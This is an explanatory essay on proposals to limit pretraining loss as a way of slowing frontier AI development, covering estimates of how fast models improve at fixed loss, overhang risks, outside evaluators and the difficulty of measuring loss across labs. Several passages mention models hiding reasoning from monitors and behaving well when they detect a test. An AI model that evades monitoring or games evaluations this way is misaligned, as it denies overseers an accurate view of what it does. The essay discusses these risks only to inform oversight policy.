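Pachocki and Kaplan are partly worried about different things. Pachocki worries that a model with a very low loss may be able to reason without writing anything down, and Kaplan worries that a model trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning may have picked up bad aims. OpenAI's researchers have found that reinforcement learning may also make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which would make them harder to monitor. That finding favours Kaplan, because it means holding the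 loss constant would not keep models easy to monitor.

### How much a limit would slow progress

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov of the research group Aether tried to measure how fast models improve when their loss stays the same. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to about a trillion parameters. For each one, Ivanov measured the base model's loss on text published after its training data ended, and looked up the finished model's score on the ECI.

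He then fitted an equation that predicts the score from two things, the loss and the release date:

score = *a* − *b* × loss + *c* × date.

The key figure is *c*, the number of points that models gain each year when their loss does not change. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so models with the same loss improved 52% as fast as the frontier, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

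If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. An advance that would otherwise take a year would take about 23 months on the central estimate, with an interval of 16 to 34 months. Ivanov adds that halving the speed would be better than not slowing progress at all, and might even be the right amount of slowing.

The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov ran it on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and the estimate hardly changed, so Ord's concern about code now looks less serious. But the sample is small, with 19 models from a handful of developers, and the estimate changed more when Ivanov restricted the sample further, for example to a single developer.

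Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. All 19 models come from a period when developers could improve both pretraining and later training, so they split their effort between the two. Under a limit, developers would put more effort into whatever remained legal, and *c* would probably rise, so "at most" halving is the accurate description.

The figures in Kaplan's reply suggest that *c* can be much higher than 6.9. Claude Sonnet gained ten points in the eight months between versions 3.5 and 3.7, or about 15 points a year, and OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the roughly 11 months between GPT-4o and o3. Anthropic's index is not identical to Epoch's, and both companies were then making a one-time move to reasoning models, so these rates may not recur. But they show how fast models can improve while their loss stays the same.

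Larsen and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for developers to reach a superhuman AI researcher through further training alone. Such a system could probably design even more capable successors despite the limit, which would then have failed to prevent the outcome that Pachocki and Kaplan both most want to avoid.

A limit on finished models would also let research continue. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's warning that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. If developers honoured a limit for a year while their methods kept improving at the pace of 2026, they could cut the loss by about 0.156 in a single step once the limit lifted. That is slightly more than the difference in loss between GPT-4 and the models that began solving open mathematical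 problems, and the people responsible for safety would have no experience with models in between.

Researchers call this stock of unused progress an overhang. Somebody could also steal it, or a company could break the agreement and use it at once. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well, and they point out that nearly every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. Under a cap on research compute, the overhang is idle or reassigned chips. Under a compulsory delay before a company may use a new model, it is finished models. They think an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the harm from the later rush outweighs the benefit of the time gained, and governments or companies could avoid much of the rush by lifting the limit gradually.

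### Several measures and outside evaluators

Kaplan wants developers to track loss along with how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic had already published in September, covers related measures: the share of AI research that AI carries out, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

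Measuring evasion directly has an obvious advantage over inferring it from loss, but it is hard because a model that is good at evading monitors may behave well when it detects a test. Measuring loss avoids this problem, since a raw model that predicts text one token at a time has little opportunity to change its behavior for a test.

Several measures are harder to game than one, but they make a poorer rule because developers need to know in advance what they may not do, and four indicators can give conflicting results. One solution is to stop a model that reaches any one of several limits. For example, with a loss limit of 0.89 and a capability limit of 145, GPT-4.5 would fail on loss and o3 on capability, while GPT-4o and o1 would pass. Developers have not yet agreed on a single figure, and this approach would require them to agree on at least two.

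Kaplan connects his measures to proposals by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has called for developers to jointly slow the development of the most advanced models. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan thinks the measures could be used with Amodei's proposal for the period after a company finishes training a new model. Amodei's essay also influenced OpenAI, which shares Anthropic's aim but disagrees about the instrument. Pachocki links to the essay where he writes that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs the disadvantage of showing competitors where OpenAI stands.

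Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company. They would have roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, and would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the key measures. Redactions were a problem in an early trial. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

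That reason is understandable, and it applies especially to loss figures, because a competitor can use them to judge how good a company's pretraining is. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin guessed that the unredacted report contained Anthropic's loss figures. If he is right, Anthropic withheld the figures in early November and chose to publish them a month later, after OpenAI had published its own. Rivals may be more willing to disclose such figures in exchange for each other's than through inspection.

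### The case for starting with loss

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who analysed OpenAI's data, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible systems for pacing AI. Mowshowitz thinks loss is a very useful measure, though it misses at least half of the picture and scores from different companies are hard to compare. He urged Anthropic, Google and others to publish their scores, arguing that seeing how each company's models change over time is enough at first. A few days before Kaplan's reply, he complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative.

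Larsen and colleagues reach a similar verdict. They judge a simple version of the proposal, in which companies agree not to train any model with a lower loss for the next few months, to be worse than other ways of slowing AI but better than none. Covering only part of the problem doesn't make a limit harmful unless it crowds out better rules, and they expect a first standard to make later additions easier. Pachocki had conceded that nobody knows how low the loss can go, or how to turn it into specific safety tests. Larsen and colleagues reply that these are reasons to be unsure when to slow down, and they think the time is now.

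Zach Stein-Perlman, who also advocates slowing AI, opposes the proposal most directly. He thinks it is a mistake to restrict which models a company may create while letting its research continue, and that loss is a poor measure even for that purpose. He would cap the compute that companies use for AI research, or require a delay before they use new models. He also doubts that anyone could soon produce strong evidence that it was safe to resume, which is a problem for any limit that developers can lift by reaching a milestone. Companies under commercial pressure will declare that they have met a vague milestone, but a demanding one may make the limit permanent, and a company that signed expecting a short pause may leave.

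Stein-Perlman is probably right that a cap on research compute would slow progress more reliably. But the loss limit has the advantage that a leading developer has asked for it. Altman called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and suggested discussing perplexity as part of the standards that companies promised to develop under the White House accord.

### From a rule between companies to a global one

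Two companies have published loss curves, but nobody can compare the figures because each company measures loss on its own code and in its own units. Faisal passes on Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, not their heights. Somebody would have to build a common test before any common limit could exist.

Choosing the units is the easier problem. Companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 200 for each. If the first model divides the passage into 250 tokens and the second into 320, their losses are 0.80 and about 0.63, so a ban on losses below 0.70 would prohibit only the second. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives 0.20 for both.

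On the day of the proposal, David Manheim, who co-authored the taxonomy of Goodhart effects in the first section, noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would reach an unadjusted limit first. OpenAI employees answered that the adjustment is easy, and Ivanov has made it for 19 models. Manheim also objected that a company that sincerely wants a common rule should not leave its rivals to explain why the first draft is unfair.

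The test text is harder to agree on. OpenAI's comes from its own codebase, which it is unlikely to share with a competitor, and its models may do better on code written in the company's own style. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of methods and data from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had improved efficiency about 12-fold in those years and better model designs 3.7-fold. They scored the models on benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, because a model has lower loss on text that resembles its training data. If most progress comes from changing the data, this bias will affect every comparison of loss between companies.

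A shared test would therefore need many kinds of text, kept secret so that nobody could train on it. The testers would also have to replace the text regularly with newer material. Each new set would be a little easier or harder to predict than the last, so they would have to run some older models on it and adjust the limit to match. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could do this fairly easily. The technical work looks manageable, but Pachocki's proposal names no such party, and whoever held the test would decide when some of the world's most valuable companies had to stop.

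Inspectors would then need access to the raw models. Companies normally release only the finished product, and an outsider cannot measure the raw model's loss by chatting with that product. Inspectors would also have to check that the raw model a company submitted was the one it had built its product on, and that the company had no better one elsewhere.

Chinese developers could in one respect be easier to check than American ones, because several publish their models' weights. Ivanov measured loss on open-weight models without asking permission. Where a developer also publishes the raw model, any laboratory with enough chips can measure its loss, although Ivanov had to leave out one large model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it did not fit on the available machine.

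But the proposal does not include China, and American companies will not hold back for long if they expect Chinese rivals to overtake them. Stein-Perlman adds that unused discoveries would accumulate under the limit, and that the pause would probably end immediately if China stole them. A rule that included China would reduce that danger, but it would also have to cover unpublished models. OpenAI and Anthropic both temporarily keep their most capable models to themselves, and a Chinese developer close to a limit would have good reason to do the same. Foreign inspectors would then have to ask for the kind of evidence that Anthropic would not let METR publish, even though Anthropic had invited METR in.
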